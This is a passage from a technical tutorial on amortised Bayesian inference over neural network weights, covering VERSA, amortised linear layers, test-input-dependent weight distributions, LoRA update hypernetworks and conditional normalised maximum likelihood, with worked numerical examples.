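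With either kind of pooling, $e$ processes each example separately. *Set Transformer* (2018) instead uses self-attention, so the representation of each example depends on all the others. A final attention step then pools the examples with learned weights instead of a plain sum. Self-attention compares every pair, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of examples. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) describes how a small set of learned vectors reduces this number. The learned vectors first attend to the examples, and the examples then attend to the result. With 1,000 examples and 32 learned vectors, this takes 64,000 comparisons instead of a million.

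Some encoders don't have order invariance built in. Mittal and colleagues include a recurrent network among the architectures they compare. It reads the examples one at a time, so it can at best learn during training to ignore their order.

### The number of outputs

A diagonal Gaussian over a million weights has two million parameters. If the encoder's last hidden layer has 256 units, the output layer that produces these parameters needs 512 million weights, about 500 times as many as the predictor has. A full covariance matrix is infeasible because it has about 500 billion distinct entries.

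Hypernetworks in general have this problem, whatever their input. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists task descriptions, class identities, the structure of the target network and noise among the inputs that researchers have used. A hypernetwork can produce fewer outputs by predicting a low-rank change to existing weights. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) does this for a frozen language model, with a hypernetwork that outputs a distribution over LoRA updates. The hypernetwork reads a single query and not a labelled context set, so the result isn't a posterior for a task, but an encoder that reads a dataset could reduce its number of outputs in the same way. VERSA reduces the number by leaving most of the predictor out of the posterior.

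### VERSA

VERSA divides the predictor into two parts. The first is a convolutional feature extractor that turns an image into 256 numbers. All tasks share its weights, which are single values without a distribution, because the data from all the meta-training tasks together determine them well. The second part is a linear classifier on those 256 features. Only the classifier changes from task to task, and only its weights are uncertain, since a handful of examples has to determine them. For a new task, VERSA works as follows:

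1. Run every context image through the feature extractor.
2. For each class, average the feature vectors of its examples. With five examples per class, five vectors of length 256 become one.
3. Pass the average through a small network with two fully connected layers and a linear output layer. It outputs a mean and a variance for each of that class's 256 weights and for its bias.
4. Do the same for every other class, using the same small network, and put the weight vectors side by side to form the classifier.
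5. Run a target image through the feature extractor, sample a score for each class, apply the softmax, and average the probabilities over several samples.

Training adjusts the feature extractor and the small network together. The objective scores only the predictions on the target set and has no KL penalty to keep the variances from shrinking.

In the fifth step, VERSA samples the class scores directly instead of sampling the weights. If the features of the target image are $h_1,\dots,h_{256}$, the score for a class is $\sum_i h_iw_i+b$. The weights and bias are independent Gaussians, so the score is also Gaussian, with mean $\sum_i h_i\mu_i+\mu_b$ and variance $\sum_i h_i^2\sigma_i^2+\sigma_b^2$. Sampling the score takes one random number per class instead of 257 and gives exactly the same distribution of predictions for a single image. Sampling the weights is better for studying how errors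 on several images are correlated, because all the images then pass through the same classifier.

#### Why the classes can be separate

The third step uses only the examples of one class, so the posterior is a product over the $C$ classes:

$$q(W\mid D)=\prod_{c=1}^{C}q\big(w_c\mid \text{examples of class }c\big).$$

The small network therefore has 514 outputs however many classes there are. A network that produced a 100-class classifier all at once would need 51,400 outputs and would work only for tasks with exactly 100 classes. VERSA can meta-train on tasks with different numbers of classes and then handle a different number at test time. After training on Omniglot tasks with 20 classes and five examples of each, it classified about 94 per cent of characters correctly when choosing among 100 classes.

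It may seem odd that the weights for one class can ignore the classes it has to be told apart from. Gordon and colleagues defend this with Bayes' rule. If all classes are equally common, the best possible classifier is

$$p(y=c\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y=c)}{\sum_{c'}p(x\mid y=c')}.$$

A softmax classifier has the same form, with the exponential of each class's score in place of $p(x\mid y=c)$. It is therefore optimal if each exponentiated score is proportional to the density of that class's images, and that density does not depend on the other classes.

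This argument concerns the best classifier, but not the posterior. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the data can determine only the differences between the classes' weights. The weights of different classes are therefore correlated in the exact posterior, and a product over classes leaves these correlations out, much as the mean-field posterior did in the two-weight example.

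Gordon and colleagues also checked the assumption that each class's weights can be inferred separately, using fifty tasks that each contained five of the ten MNIST digits. They fitted a posterior to each task without an encoder, so a digit's weights were free to differ between tasks. With 16 features, the posterior means for each digit clustered together across tasks. With only two features, some clusters overlapped, and in tasks that contained both 1s and 2s, the weights for the 2s moved away from their usual position. Inferring each class separately seems safe when the feature space has enough dimensions for all the classes, and 256 is probably enough for these benchmarks. They compared only posterior means, so the uncertainty about a class may still vary between tasks.

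The averaging is a more serious concern because it discards the number of examples in each class. This does little harm on Omniglot, where every class in a task has the same number of examples. In a medical task with 95 healthy patients and five ill ones, VERSA would receive no direct information that illness is rare, or that it has far more evidence about the healthy class.

#### What adapting only the last layer achieves

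On miniImageNet, a benchmark of small colour photographs, VERSA reached 67.4 per cent accuracy on five-class tasks with five examples per class. MAML, which learns starting weights and then adapts all of them to each task with a few gradient steps, reached 63.1 per cent. VERSA processed 1,000 such tasks in 53.5 seconds, compared with 302.9 seconds for MAML.

VERSA does less well against prototypical networks, which assign an image to the class whose average feature vector is nearest. If $\bar h_c$ is that average, this amounts to a linear classifier with weights $\bar h_c$ and bias $-\tfrac12\lVert\bar h_c\rVert^2$, which is VERSA with a fixed formula in place of the small network and no uncertainty. With one example per class, VERSA was clearly more accurate, at 53.4 per cent against 46.6. With five, prototypical networks reached 65.8 per cent under the same training conditions and 68.2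 per cent when trained on 20-class tasks. At least with five examples per class, VERSA's more elaborate encoder has to be justified by its uncertainty rather than its accuracy.

For regression, Gordon and colleagues made a different part of the predictor uncertain. The task was to draw an object from any angle, given one or more views of it. The image generator used the same weights for every object, and the encoder output a distribution over a vector that the generator received as an extra input. Feeding a fixed vector into a fully connected layer has the same effect as shifting that layer's biases, so this also adapts a large network through a few numbers. The mean squared error on unseen objects was 0.0108 after one view and 0.0069 after five.

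#### Distributions over weight updates

*Hypernetwork approach to Bayesian MAML* (Borycki, Kubacki and colleagues, 2022) keeps one set of shared classifier weights and trains the encoder to output a distribution over the change to those weights that each task needs. One version of the system, BayesianHMAML, uses a diagonal Gaussian. In another version, the encoder controls a normalising flow, an invertible transformation of noise like the one in Krueger and colleagues' Bayesian hypernetworks. The encoder sorts the examples by class instead of pooling them, which fixes the order of the classes but not, by itself, the order of examples within a class.

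### The amortised linear layer

VERSA does not model uncertainty in its feature extractor. To model it in every layer without an enormous output, Rochussen and Fortuin build on an observation by Ober and Aitchison (2020) in *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks*. If we fix the weights of every layer except the last in a regression network with Gaussian noise, the last layer is a linear model whose inputs are the activations of the layer below. It therefore has an exact Gaussian posterior, by the same algebra as in the one-weight example.

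Hidden layers have no labels to fit, so Ober and Aitchison learn target values for them. They pass learned inputs, called inducing points, through the network and give every hidden layer learned targets and precisions for these inputs. Linear regression onto the targets then gives a posterior for each layer. On a curve-fitting problem with a gap in the training inputs, this method came closer to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than the other variational methods did, and its uncertainty in the gap was sensible. On CIFAR-10 it reached 86.7 per cent accuracy, against 80.3 for mean-field inference. But it has no encoder, and it has to learn new inducing points and targets for each dataset.

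In 2023, two closely related works turned the inducing-point method into an encoder. *Amortised Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rochussen, 2023) introduced the amortised pseudo-observation variational inference Bayesian neural network (APOVI-BNN), and Ashman and colleagues describe the same approach. The real examples replace the inducing points, and a network reads each example and outputs that example's target values for the hidden units.

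Ashman and colleagues compared the APOVI-BNN with an amortised mean-field encoder, in which a network reads each example and outputs a Gaussian factor for every weight. Multiplying these factors by the prior gives a posterior with no correlations between weights. They trained both encoders on datasets that each contained 10 to 20 points from a smooth random curve. Only the APOVI-BNN gave sensible predictions on a new curve, whether the encoders had trained on one dataset or on 100. Both encoders process examples one at a time, so the form of the posterior probably explains the difference. The evidence consists of plots for one unseen dataset, and Ashman and colleagues call the results very preliminary.

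#### The calculation, layer by layer

The 2026 version by Rochussen and Fortuin gives each layer its own inference network and proceeds as follows:

1. The layer's inference network reads one labelled example $(x_n,y_n)$ at a time. For each unit in the layer it outputs a pseudo-observation $\tilde y_n$, which is a target for the unit's value before the activation function, and a noise level $\sigma_n$. A high noise level means that the example should have little influence on that unit.
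2. Bayesian linear regression from the layer's inputs to the pseudo-observations gives a Gaussian posterior over each unit's incoming weights.
3. A sample from this posterior fixes the layer's weights.
4. The context inputs pass through the sampled layer and its activation function, and become the inputs to the next layer.
5. The process repeats up to the last layer, where the real labels can replace the pseudo-observations.

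For the second step, let $H$ be the matrix whose $n$th row contains the layer's inputs for example $n$, let $\tilde y$ be the column of pseudo-observations for one unit, and let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $1/\sigma_n^2$. If the prior on the unit's incoming weights is $\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$, the posterior is $\mathcal N(m,S)$ with

$$S^{-1}=\Sigma^{-1}+H^\top\Lambda H,\qquad m=S\left(\Sigma^{-1}\mu+H^\top\Lambda\tilde y\right).$$

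Both $H^\top\Lambda H$ and $H^\top\Lambda\tilde y$ are sums over examples, so the order of the examples doesn't matter. Because these are sums and not averages, each further example adds precision, and an empty context set returns the prior.

In the earlier predictor with 151 weights, each of the 50 hidden units has two incoming weights, counting the bias, so the first layer requires 50 regressions with two unknowns each. The output unit has 51 incoming weights and requires one regression with 51 unknowns. The inference network for the hidden layer outputs 100 numbers per example, a pseudo-observation and a noise level for each unit. If the predictor had a second hidden layer of 50 units, that layer would have 2,550 weights, and describing their posterior, with correlations among the weights into each unit, would take 68,850 numbers. The inference network for that layer would still output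 only 100 numbers per example, and the regression formulas would use them to compute the posterior.

Each layer's posterior is Gaussian given the earlier weights, but the joint posterior over the whole network is not, because the activations in $H$ depend nonlinearly on those weights. The method therefore captures dependence between layers without storing a covariance matrix for all the weights. However, every complete sample needs its own pass through the regressions after the first layer, whereas VERSA computes its posterior once and can then draw any number of samples with almost no extra computation.

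#### Reweighting an example

In the one-weight example, both points had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the posterior had mean 0.990 and standard deviation 0.218. Suppose the encoder instead assigns a noise level of 2 to the second point, $(2,\,2.2)$, and leaves its label alone. The formulas give

$$S^{-1}=1+\frac{1^2}{0.5^2}+\frac{2^2}{2^2}=6,\qquad m=\frac16\left(\frac{1\times0.8}{0.5^2}+\frac{2\times2.2}{2^2}\right)=\frac{4.3}{6}=0.717.$$

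The standard deviation is $1/\sqrt6=0.408$. The second point now contributes 1 unit of precision instead of 16, so the posterior is close to that from the first point alone, which had mean 0.64 and standard deviation 0.447.

Changing the pseudo-observation, by contrast, shifts only the mean, because the formula for $S$ doesn't contain $\tilde y$. If the encoder kept the noise at 0.5 but replaced the label 2.2 with 1.5, the mean would fall to 0.724, almost the same as before, while the standard deviation would stay at 0.218. Within a layer, the inference network can therefore widen or narrow the posterior only through the noise levels, so they are the first place to look when an encoder of this kind is overconfident.

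The inference network in this example processes $(2,\,2.2)$ on its own, so it assigns that point the same noise level in every dataset that contains it. It can learn that points of a certain kind are usually unreliable, but it can't detect that a point disagrees with the rest of its dataset. Rochussen and Fortuin offer a variant whose inference networks are transformers that process the whole context set together, and they used it to fill in missing pixels in images of handwritten digits.

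Amortised linear layers can also be used in the predictor's own attention blocks, which gives a transformer with uncertain weights. Its target inputs attend to each other, so the prediction for one input depends on which other inputs the user asks about. In a demonstration with 100 target inputs between −5 and 5, adding another input at 100 drastically changed the predictions for the original inputs.

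### Cost and minibatching

The regressions are expensive in wide layers. For a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs, $d_{\text{out}}$ units and $n$ context examples, Rochussen and Fortuin give the running time as proportional to

$$n\,d_{\text{in}}^3\,d_{\text{out}}.$$

The cubic term comes from inverting a $d_{\text{in}}\times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix, which must be done separately for each unit because each has its own noise levels. If all layers are equally wide, the time grows with the fourth power of width, so going from 64 units per layer to 1,024 multiplies it by about 65,000. In practice, the time depends less on $n$ than the formula implies, because a program can sum $H^\top\Lambda H$ over all examples and invert only once per unit.

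Ober and Aitchison reduce the computation by a factor of the layer's width by giving all the units in a layer the same precisions, so that one inversion serves the whole layer. They still had difficulty scaling their method to the wide layers of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. If the prior correlates all the weights in a layer, not just those that feed the same unit, the computation grows with the sixth power of width. For the handwritten digits, Rochussen and Fortuin's predictor had four hidden layers of 64 units, and training took two runs of about 20 hours each on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

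Large context sets cause a separate problem, which is memory. Ashman and colleagues had to pass the whole dataset through the encoder at once, and they regarded minibatching as impossible. Rochussen and Fortuin found an exact solution in a basic property of Bayes' rule: the posterior after one batch can serve as the prior for the next. In the one-weight example, the first point alone gives precision 5 and mean 0.64. Taking that as the prior and adding the second point, with its original noise of 0.5, gives precision $5+16=21$ and mean

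$$\frac{5\times0.64+4\times2\times2.2}{21}=\frac{20.8}{21}=0.990,$$

exactly as when both points arrive together.

In a deep predictor, the second layer's regression needs activations computed with first-layer weights that reflect the whole context set. The program must therefore process every batch for the first layer and sample that layer's weights before returning to the first batch for the second layer. A predictor with four layers of weights requires four passes over the data, but memory use depends on the batch size instead of the size of the context set.

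That saving applies only at prediction time, because backpropagation during training needs the intermediate results of every batch. Rochussen and Fortuin propose computing gradients through only one randomly chosen batch. This makes the gradients noisier and may bias them in ways that Rochussen and Fortuin haven't analysed. Attention in the encoder also rules out exact minibatching, because splitting the context set changes which examples can influence each other.

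New data are harder to handle once the earlier examples are no longer available, because new first-layer weights would require passing those examples through the network again. Rochussen and Fortuin therefore keep the sampled weights of the earlier layers and update only the last layer's posterior. They report that this works well in practice but gets worse as the predictor gets deeper.

### Choosing a design

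Which weights to make uncertain depends mainly on the number of available tasks and the size of the predictor. *HyperTransformer* (2022) describes a transformer that reads a context set and outputs single values for the weights of a small convolutional network. Generating only the last layer was enough to match or beat several established methods, and generating all the weights helped further only when the network was small enough. The last layer is therefore the natural place to start for a large image classifier. However, a shared feature extractor may map an unfamiliar input to familiar-looking features, and uncertainty in the last layer can't correct for that.

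The opposite choice suits problems with few tasks. Ashman and colleagues argue that a large set of shared weights overfits with so few tasks, and that adapting a small part of the network works only if the tasks are very similar. A predictor whose weights all come from the posterior has no shared weights to overfit, but its inference networks still have to learn from the same few tasks.

Mittal and colleagues find that a Gaussian posterior often does poorly, and use flows as a more flexible alternative. In the layer-by-layer posterior, the KL penalty for each layer has a closed form, given the sampled weights of the layers before it. For a flow, the penalty has to be estimated from samples, which adds noise to training. Borycki and colleagues use five samples per task.

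| Decision | Option | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which weights are uncertain | Last layer | Large predictors and many similar tasks | No uncertainty about the features |
| | All layers | Small predictors, especially with few tasks | Many more weights to infer, at a cost that rises steeply with width in the amortised linear layer |
| How to combine examples | Sum or average | Large context sets, which can arrive in batches | No comparison between examples before pooling; an average also loses their number |
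| | Attention | Small context sets in which examples need comparing | Cost grows with the square of the number of examples, and exact minibatching is lost |
| Form of the posterior | Diagonal Gaussian | Last-layer classifiers and a first version of any system | No correlations between weights |
| | Gaussian for each layer, given the layers before | Narrow predictors that need good uncertainty between data points | One matrix inversion per unit, repeated for every sample |
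| | Flow | Posteriors with several peaks or strongly curved shapes | More to train, and a KL penalty that needs sampling |

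## Letting the encoder see the test input

VERSA and the amortised linear layer compute a weight distribution from the context set alone and pass the test input $x_*$ only to the predictor. Some systems also pass the test input to the encoder, so each input gets its own distribution $q_\phi(w\mid x_*,D)$. In an ordinary predictive model, an input without a label carries no information about the weights, so the benefit of doing this is not obvious.

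### Why the exact posterior does not depend on the test input

Adding an unlabelled input to the data changes the posterior by one factor:

$$p(w\mid D,x_*)=\frac{p(x_*\mid w,D)}{p(x_*\mid D)}\;p(w\mid D).$$

The predictor models the labels given the inputs, but not how the inputs are distributed. The probability of seeing $x_*$ is therefore the same for every $w$, so the fraction $p(x_*\mid w,D)/p(x_*\mid D)$ in Bayes' rule equals 1 and $p(w\mid D,x_*)=p(w\mid D)$.

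In the one-weight example, only labelled points add to the precision, each by $4x^2$, so the posterior keeps its mean of 0.990 and standard deviation of 0.218 whether the test input $x_*$ is 1 or 100. The standard deviation of the prediction $wx_*$ still grows with the input, from 0.218 to 21.8. So one fixed posterior can give different uncertainty at different inputs without the encoder reading $x_*$.

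There are still two good reasons to let the encoder see the test input. First, the input may reveal which domain it comes from. The cancellation above fails if some hidden factor, such as the type of image or the hospital that took the scan, affects both the inputs and the right weights. Suppose two domains are equally common, the right slope is 1.0 in the first and 0.4 in the second, and an input of 3 is four times as common in the first. Seeing that input raises the probability of the first domain from 0.5 to 0.8, and the expected slope from 0.70 to 0.88. An exact Bayesian calculation that modelled the domains would also use this information about the weights.

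The other reason is that seeing the test input can improve the approximation. In the earlier two-weight example, the best mean-field posterior gave a standard deviation of 0.31 at both $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, where the exact values were 0.22 and 1.41. An encoder that sees the test input can choose a different mean-field Gaussian for each input. Giving both weights a variance of 0.024 for the first input and 1 for the second reproduces both exact values. The test input provides no information about the weights, but it lets the encoder match the uncertainty in the one direction that matters for this prediction.

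*Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) similarly argues that weight distributions should depend on the input, because a single variational posterior can react too weakly to inputs far from the training data. In one version of FDN, each layer's weight distribution depends only on the previous layer's activations.

### Reading the domain from a single image

The most direct test of the domain argument is domain generalisation, where a classifier trains on several kinds of images and then has to handle a new kind. In *Learning to Learn with Variational Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2020) first write the distribution over the classifier's weights as dependent on the test input, but then replace it with one inferred from the training domains alone. Xiao, Zhen and colleagues (2022) keep the dependence on the test input in *Learning to Generalize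 across Domains on Single Test Samples*.

Like VERSA, their system shares one feature extractor across all domains and treats only the final classifier's weights as uncertain. The training domains are called source domains. Each training step imitates the move to an unseen domain:

1. Pick one source domain at random as the meta-target $T'$. The others form the meta-source $S'$.
2. Average the features of the meta-source images in each class. These class centres show what distinguishes the classes.
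3. From the class centres, compute a Gaussian over classifier weights and draw a sample.
4. Pass this sample and the features of one meta-target image $x$, without its label, to a second network. It outputs the adapted distribution $q(w\mid x,S')$.
5. Give the same second network the class centres of the labelled meta-target images. It outputs another distribution, the meta-prior $p(w\mid T')$.
6. Score the adapted classifier on the label of $x$, and penalise its distance from the meta-prior.

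The last step maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the correct label:

$$\log p(y\mid x,T')\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{q(w\mid x,S')}\left[\log p(y\mid x,w)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left[q(w\mid x,S')\,\|\,p(w\mid T')\right].$$

The name "meta-prior" is slightly misleading because, unlike an ordinary prior, this distribution comes from labelled examples of the domain that $q$ must infer from a single image. It works more like a teacher. The bound doesn't ensure that classifiers drawn from the meta-prior are accurate, so Xiao and colleagues add the cross-entropy of these classifiers as a second loss.

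The system does not use the meta-prior at test time, when it has no labelled images from the new domain. It combines the class centres of all the source domains with the features of the one test image to produce a classifier in a single pass, without fine-tuning.

#### How much the test image helps

The main experiment used PACS, a set of 9,991 images in seven classes and four domains (photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). Each domain in turn served as the unseen one. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, with ResNet-18 as the feature extractor.

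| Version | Art painting | Sketch | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the test image | 79.34 | 76.21 | 82.19 |
| With it, joined directly to the class centres | 81.06 | 77.10 | 83.26 |
| With it, in two stages, but no loss on the meta-prior | 80.00 | 77.20 | 82.64 |
| Full method | 82.02 | 78.96 | 84.15 |

The full method gains almost two points, but the test image may not account for all of that. Xiao and colleagues describe the first version as trained on the bound alone, which suggests that it also lacked the extra loss on the meta-prior. If so, the third row is the fairest comparison, and the gain falls to 0.45 points, with a reported spread of about 0.3 on each mean. The test image seems to help mainly when combined with a well-trained meta-prior.

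Xiao and colleagues found better evidence for the domain explanation by changing how they divided the training images into domains. Accuracy was 84.15 per cent with the real domain labels, 83.06 per cent with automatically found clusters and 82.07 per cent with a random division, which is about the same as without the test image. A random division produces "domains" that all look alike, so training on them doesn't teach the encoder how an image's style should change the classifier. These results are what we should expect if the benefit comes from recognising the domain, and they mean that the method needs training data with shifts resembling those at test time.

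The method struggles with images that contain several objects or a cluttered background, because everything in the image influences the classifier. Accuracy also remained lowest of the four domains on sketches, which contain less information to adapt to.

#### An incentive for overconfidence

All these results are accuracies. Xiao and colleagues did not report calibration, and the one-weight example shows a specific reason to measure it.

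Suppose the meta-prior is the exact posterior, with precision 21, and the test input is 3. The encoder receives the input but not its label, so its optimal output maximises the bound averaged over the labels that might occur. This output is a Gaussian with the same mean as the meta-prior and precision $21+4\times3^2=57$. It is the posterior that would result if the test input had come with a label exactly on the fitted line. The standard deviation of the weight falls from 0.218 to 0.132, although the unlabelled input provides no evidence about the weight.

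The narrowing occurs because the bound averages the log-probabilities from the individual sampled classifiers, which favours samples that agree. If the objective instead took the logarithm of the average probability, the exact posterior would be optimal in this example. Xiao and colleagues argue that adding $x$ as an input makes their bound tighter. The best available $q$ cannot get worse, since the encoder can ignore $x$, but the tighter bound may come with a distribution over weights that is too narrow.

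### A weight distribution from a query alone

A question to a language model often reveals its domain more clearly than an image does, since a request for a proof is worded very differently from a request for a diagnosis. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, by Khan, Ramji and colleagues, relies on this. Its hypernetwork maps the frozen model's hidden states for the query to a distribution over LoRA updates. All the labelled information is stored in the hypernetwork's parameters, which Khan and colleagues trained on about 1.3 million queries with responses.

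They tried two forms of distribution. The Gaussian form gives every entry of the two LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$ its own mean and standard deviation. For the language model Qwen3-1.7B, that means 5.5 million random entries, and a sample may land far from any useful update.

The convex-hull form avoids this by mixing 50 LoRA updates $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_{50}$ trained beforehand. The hypernetwork outputs a Gaussian over 50 scores. A softmax turns each sample of scores into non-negative proportions $\pi_j$ that add up to 1, and the sampled update is

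$$\Delta=\sum_{j=1}^{50}\pi_j\,\Delta_j.$$

Every sample is then a weighted average of updates that already work, though the method can't reach anything outside their range.

#### Does the distribution improve the answer?

The first comparison, which involves no sampling at test time, is between the mean update of the learned distribution and the single update produced by a hypernetwork of the same design. Khan and colleagues summarise the gain as 4.6 to 11.7 per cent, but their detailed results are less uniform. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, first for the single-update hypernetwork and then for the mean of the distribution.

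| Language model | Gaussian form | Convex-hull form |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.7 → 21.1 | 19.5 → 31.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.3 → 27.1 | 36.3 → 38.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.3 → 48.4 | 50.1 → 55.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4 → 50.5 | 56.6 → 56.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.4 → 61.5 | 67.1 → 65.3 |

Only three of the ten gains reach 4.6 points, and the convex-hull form loses accuracy on the two largest models. The two columns can't be compared, because the 50 reference updates had three extra passes over the training data.

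Where the mean does improve, Khan and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the noise in training. Sampling around the predicted update favours regions where nearby updates also work, which makes the mean more robust. This regularisation would help even if the width of the distribution were unrelated to the actual uncertainty.

In the second comparison, the system samples several updates, answers the question once with each adapted model and takes a majority vote. With 32 votes, this beat repeatedly sampling text from the corresponding single-update model in three of six cases across Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B. The convex-hull form scored 41.1 per cent against 35.7 per cent on Gemma, but 71.1 against 72.4 on Qwen3-4B.

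#### Why the spread is not a measure of uncertainty

The training loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the response, with no prior and no KL penalty, which encourages variance collapse. Khan and colleagues observed the variance shrinking and countered it with a best-of-$K$ loss, which draws $K$ updates and trains only on the most successful one. Because one good draw is enough, this loss penalises a wide distribution only slightly, and the penalty shrinks as $K$ grows.

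This keeps the samples diverse enough to search through, but it also makes the width depend on a setting the designer picks, not only on how much the query and the training data leave undetermined. Khan and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so their results don't show whether the sampled models disagree more when the answer is wrong. An easy check would be to group the questions by the winning answer's share of the 32 votes and compare that share with the accuracy in each group.

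Their remaining experiments do support the idea that a query is useful because it identifies a domain. In one, they averaged the updates generated for half of a benchmark's questions and applied the result to the other half without running the hypernetwork again. The averaged update was still effective. In another, the advantage of generated updates over one shared LoRA grew as they increased the number of training domains from 4 to 512.

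### Letting the input set only the noise

There is a more cautious design in which the input affects how uncertain the weights are but not where they are centred. Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, apply it to ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on one dataset. Each entry of the matrix $A$ has a learned value $\theta$, and a small network reads the input and outputs a single number $\alpha(x)$ that scales all the variances:

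$$w\sim\mathcal N\big(\theta,\;\alpha(x)\,\theta^2\big).$$

With $\alpha(x)=0.04$, every entry has a standard deviation equal to a fifth of its size. Because the mean doesn't depend on the input, a user who needs no uncertainty can merge the mean update into the model and run it as fast as before.

Training maximises an ELBO, so this method has a KL penalty. The prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\theta^2p/(1-p)$, where $p$ acts as a dropout rate. By the formula for the KL divergence between two Gaussians, the penalty for each entry is smallest at $\alpha=p/(1-p)$, whatever the value of $\theta$. The penalty therefore keeps the noise from vanishing but does not restrain the learned values.

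Coscia and colleagues did measure the quality of the uncertainty. On four image classification datasets, BaLoRA's expected calibration error differed only slightly from LoRA's, being 0.06 to 0.13 percentage points lower on three and 0.01 points higher on the fourth. On a harder test, predicting the band gap (an electronic property) of porous crystals, the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.346, compared with 0.309 for an ensemble of separately trained LoRA models. BaLoRA has the practical advantage of needing only one training run, but with a correlation of 0.346, many large errors still come without high predicted uncertainty.

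### Trying each label in turn

*Conditional normalised maximum likelihood* measures how easily the predictor could fit each possible label at the test input $x_*$, rather than treating the input as evidence about the weights. For each label $i$, it adds $(x_*,i)$ to the training data, refits the predictor, and records the probability that the refitted predictor gives to $i$. It then divides these probabilities by their sum to get the prediction.

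Near the training data, a wrong label conflicts with the labels of nearby examples, so the refitted predictor can't give it a high probability. Far from the data, the predictor can fit almost any label, so the prediction approaches a uniform distribution, as explained in *MURAL* (2021), which uses the method to learn rewards for reinforcement learning. The method's formal justification is that it minimises the worst-case regret, which is the log-probability lost relative to a predictor refitted with the true label.

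The obstacle is having to retrain the predictor on all the data for every label of every test input. Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, replace the training data with an approximate posterior $q(w)$, computed once. For each label they solve

$$\hat w_i=\arg\max_w\;\big[\log p(i\mid x_*,w)+\log q(w)\big],$$

and then normalise the probabilities $p(i\mid x_*,\hat w_i)$. "Amortised" here means only that the work of summarising the training data serves all later test inputs. The method has no encoder, and every label still needs its own small optimisation. But it accepts any $q$ with a density that can be computed, so an encoder could supply $q(w\mid D)$ for a new task.

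A classifier with one weight shows the effect. Let the probability of class 1 be the logistic function of $wx$, and let $q$ have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the predicted probability of class 1.

| Test input | Using the mean weight | Averaging over $q$ | Trying each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

At 5, a moderate change in the weight is enough to make class 0 likely, so the method gives close to even odds. This result depends on the width of $q$. If its standard deviation were 0.2, a change that large would be implausible and the method would return 0.98, so it can't correct for a posterior that is too narrow.

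The method can also make predictions too uncertain. A flexible network can fit any label at almost any input, which would make every prediction uniform. Zhou and Levine use a prior on the weights to limit this. They also prove that a Gaussian $q$ gives nearly the same predictions as full retraining when the dataset is large, but the proof assumes a smooth and convex loss, which deep networks don't have. Computation time may rule the method out first, because a problem with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 optimisations for each test input, which gives up most of the speed an encoder was meant to provide.

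### One test input or several

In all the methods above, each test input is processed on its own. Some systems instead let several test inputs influence each other, and this has a price. A model's predictions are *consistent* if asking about an additional input doesn't change the answers to the others. For two inputs, the condition is

$$\int p(y_1,y_2\mid x_1,x_2,D)\,dy_2=p(y_1\mid x_1,D).$$

A standard predictor with sampled weights satisfies this condition automatically. Once we fix the weights, the label at $x_1$ depends only on $x_1$, so integrating over $y_2$ leaves a prediction at $x_1$ that doesn't depend on $x_2$.

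Rochussen and Fortuin show that this argument fails for their attention-based predictor, whose answers changed after one distant query. The posterior over the weights stays the same, but $y_1$ now depends on all the inputs together.

A crude version of attention reproduces the problem in the one-weight example. Suppose the predictor replaces each input with the average of itself and the mean of all the inputs in the query. It predicts $0.990\times2=1.98$ when the query contains only 2. When the query also contains 100, it replaces the 2 with 26.5 and predicts 26.2 for the same point. No single random function could produce both answers. Rochussen and Fortuin note that this is harmless when the set of test inputs never changes, as when a model fills in an image and always predicts the same grid of pixels.

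The mixing can also happen before the weights or other hidden variables are inferred. *Transductive Decoupled Variational Inference for Few-Shot Classification* (Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2022) computes each image's features from all the labelled and unlabelled images in a task. Its random variables describe images, not weights, but a prediction may still change when the other images in the batch change. Tent, which fine-tunes a model on a batch of unlabelled test images, has the same property. When Xiao and colleagues gave it digits at three different rotations in one batch, it adapted less well than when each batch had a single rotation. Their own method was unaffected because it processes one image at a time.

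Weights that depend on one input therefore keep each prediction independent of the other queries, but they can give the wrong uncertainty for joint predictions. Suppose we want the total of the outputs at inputs 3 and 4 in the one-weight example. If both outputs share a single weight, their errors add up, and the total has a standard deviation of $7\times0.218=1.53$. If the system draws a separate weight for each input, the errors partly cancel and the standard deviation falls to $5\times0.218=1.09$, which is too low.

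Using the same random noise $\epsilon$ for every input, with $w=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\epsilon$, corrects this case and keeps the predictions consistent, but it doesn't guarantee the right correlations between them. In the two-weight example, the input-specific Gaussians can match the exact uncertainty at $(1,1)$ and at $(1,0)$. With shared noise, however, the covariance between the two predictions is 0.11, compared with 0.024 under the exact posterior.

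An encoder that reads the test input is best suited to problems in which each prediction is used on its own and the inputs come from recognisably different domains. A single posterior $q(w\mid D)$ for all inputs is safer when predictions will be added together, compared or used to choose the next measurement. To check whether other inputs in a batch affect a prediction, a developer can fix the random noise and run the same input alone and in several different batches. If the predictions differ by more than rounding error, the other inputs are affecting them.

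## Choosing the training objective

The encoder's architecture determines which weight distributions it can output, and the training objective determines which of them it learns to output. Rochussen and Fortuin judge an objective by three aims:

- an **accurate posterior**, meaning that the encoder's output is close to the exact posterior;
- a **faithful prior**, meaning that weights drawn from the prior generate datasets that look like the real tasks;
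- **good predictions**, meaning that the posterior predictive for the target labels is close to their true distribution.

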